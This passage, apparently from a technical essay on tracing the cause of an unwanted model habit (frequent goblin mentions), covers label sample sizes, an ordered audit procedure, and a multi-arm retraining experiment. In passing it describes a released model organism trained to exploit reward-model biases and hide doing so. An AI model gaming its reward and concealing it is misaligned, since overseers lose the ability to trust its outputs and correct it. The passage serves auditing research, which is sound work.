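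Their earlier example, in which strain raises the preference for comforting answers from 50% to 65% in a fifth of the labels, shows how much these records would help. An auditor who knew which labels were affected would need about 170 from each group to detect the difference. An auditor who could only compare a whole affected batch with an unaffected one would need about 4,300 labels per batch, because the preference would rise only from 50% to 53%. Both figures assume independent labels. If labelers work in groups of 200 whose judgements are slightly correlated, as in another of their examples, the required number could be about 21 times as large.

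The proposed pilot study would use only public models. It would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tülu 3, from before and after preference training, to check whether the measures of comfort and advice are reliable. GPT-4o judged many of the preference pairs for that model, so the pilot couldn't test how strain affects human labelers. An experiment could test this by comparing labels given under neutral and stressful conditions, but it would need ethical review. A gentler design would randomize the order of tasks that labelers were going to do anyway, so that some judged the comparison pairs before the distressing material and others after.

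### The order of an investigation

Retraining a large model is expensive, so an investigator should first use cheaper tests to narrow the list of suspects:

1. Count the habit on a fixed set of prompts in every saved version of the model. Counts from public use also change when the users change.
2. Find the training stage in which the habit first grew, and check whether it grew only for some system prompts, subjects or languages.
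3. For each reward used in that stage, compare the scores of answers to the same task with and without the feature. Then repeat the comparison for the leading suspect on tasks that played no part in choosing it.
4. Rewrite the answers to separate the feature from whatever accompanies it, and score them again.
5. Search the labels and any reused answers, and compare them with data from before the habit appeared.
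6. Write down how much the habit should shrink if the suspect is the cause, and then retrain without the suspect.

A team can practice this on a model whose bias is already known. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one for this purpose in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. It was trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four teams had investigated an earlier version in an auditing game. Such a model is a harder test than a goblin count because investigators have to find the habit as well as its source.

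### Retraining to test the cause

The final step is to test the suspected cause in an experiment with separate arms. The investigator repeats the training from the last checkpoint before the habit grew, changing only that cause. For the goblins, removing the Nerdy reward would also remove everything else the policy learned from it. A narrower change is to replace creature words with neutral ones before the reward model scores an answer, so that the policy can still earn rewards for being playful but not for using those words.

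With reused answers as a second suspect, this takes four arms:

| Nerdy reward | Reused answers with creature words | Reused answers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the original text | Both suspects present | Only the reward present |
| Scores text with creature words replaced | Only the reused answers present | Neither present |

The arm with both suspected causes has to reproduce the habit. Otherwise, the rerun has failed to recreate the original conditions, and the investigator can't use the other arms to explain what happened. If mentions of goblins increase even in the arm with neither suspected cause, the investigator has missed a cause. Replacing the words won't remove a preference for the playful style around them, so a fifth arm without the Nerdy reward would show whether that style leads the model to mention goblins.

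As an invented example, suppose that goblins appeared in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary answers before this stage and 4 afterwards, and that replacing the words before scoring reduced the 4 to 1.5. The shift in log-odds would fall from 1.39 to 0.41, so the reward's preference for the words would account for about 70% of the original shift. Telling 4 in 10,000 from 1.5 in 10,000 takes about 69,000 answers per arm. If goblins were 78 times as common under the Nerdy prompt, about 860 answers would be enough there. But those answers would test only the reward's direct effect, not the habit that puzzled OpenAI, which appeared without the prompt.

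Each arm also needs several runs, for the reasons given earlier. A developer who can't afford them on the large model can run the arms on a small one. If mentions of goblins spread from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones in the small model, the proposed mechanism is possible, but the large model's goblins may still have come from somewhere else.
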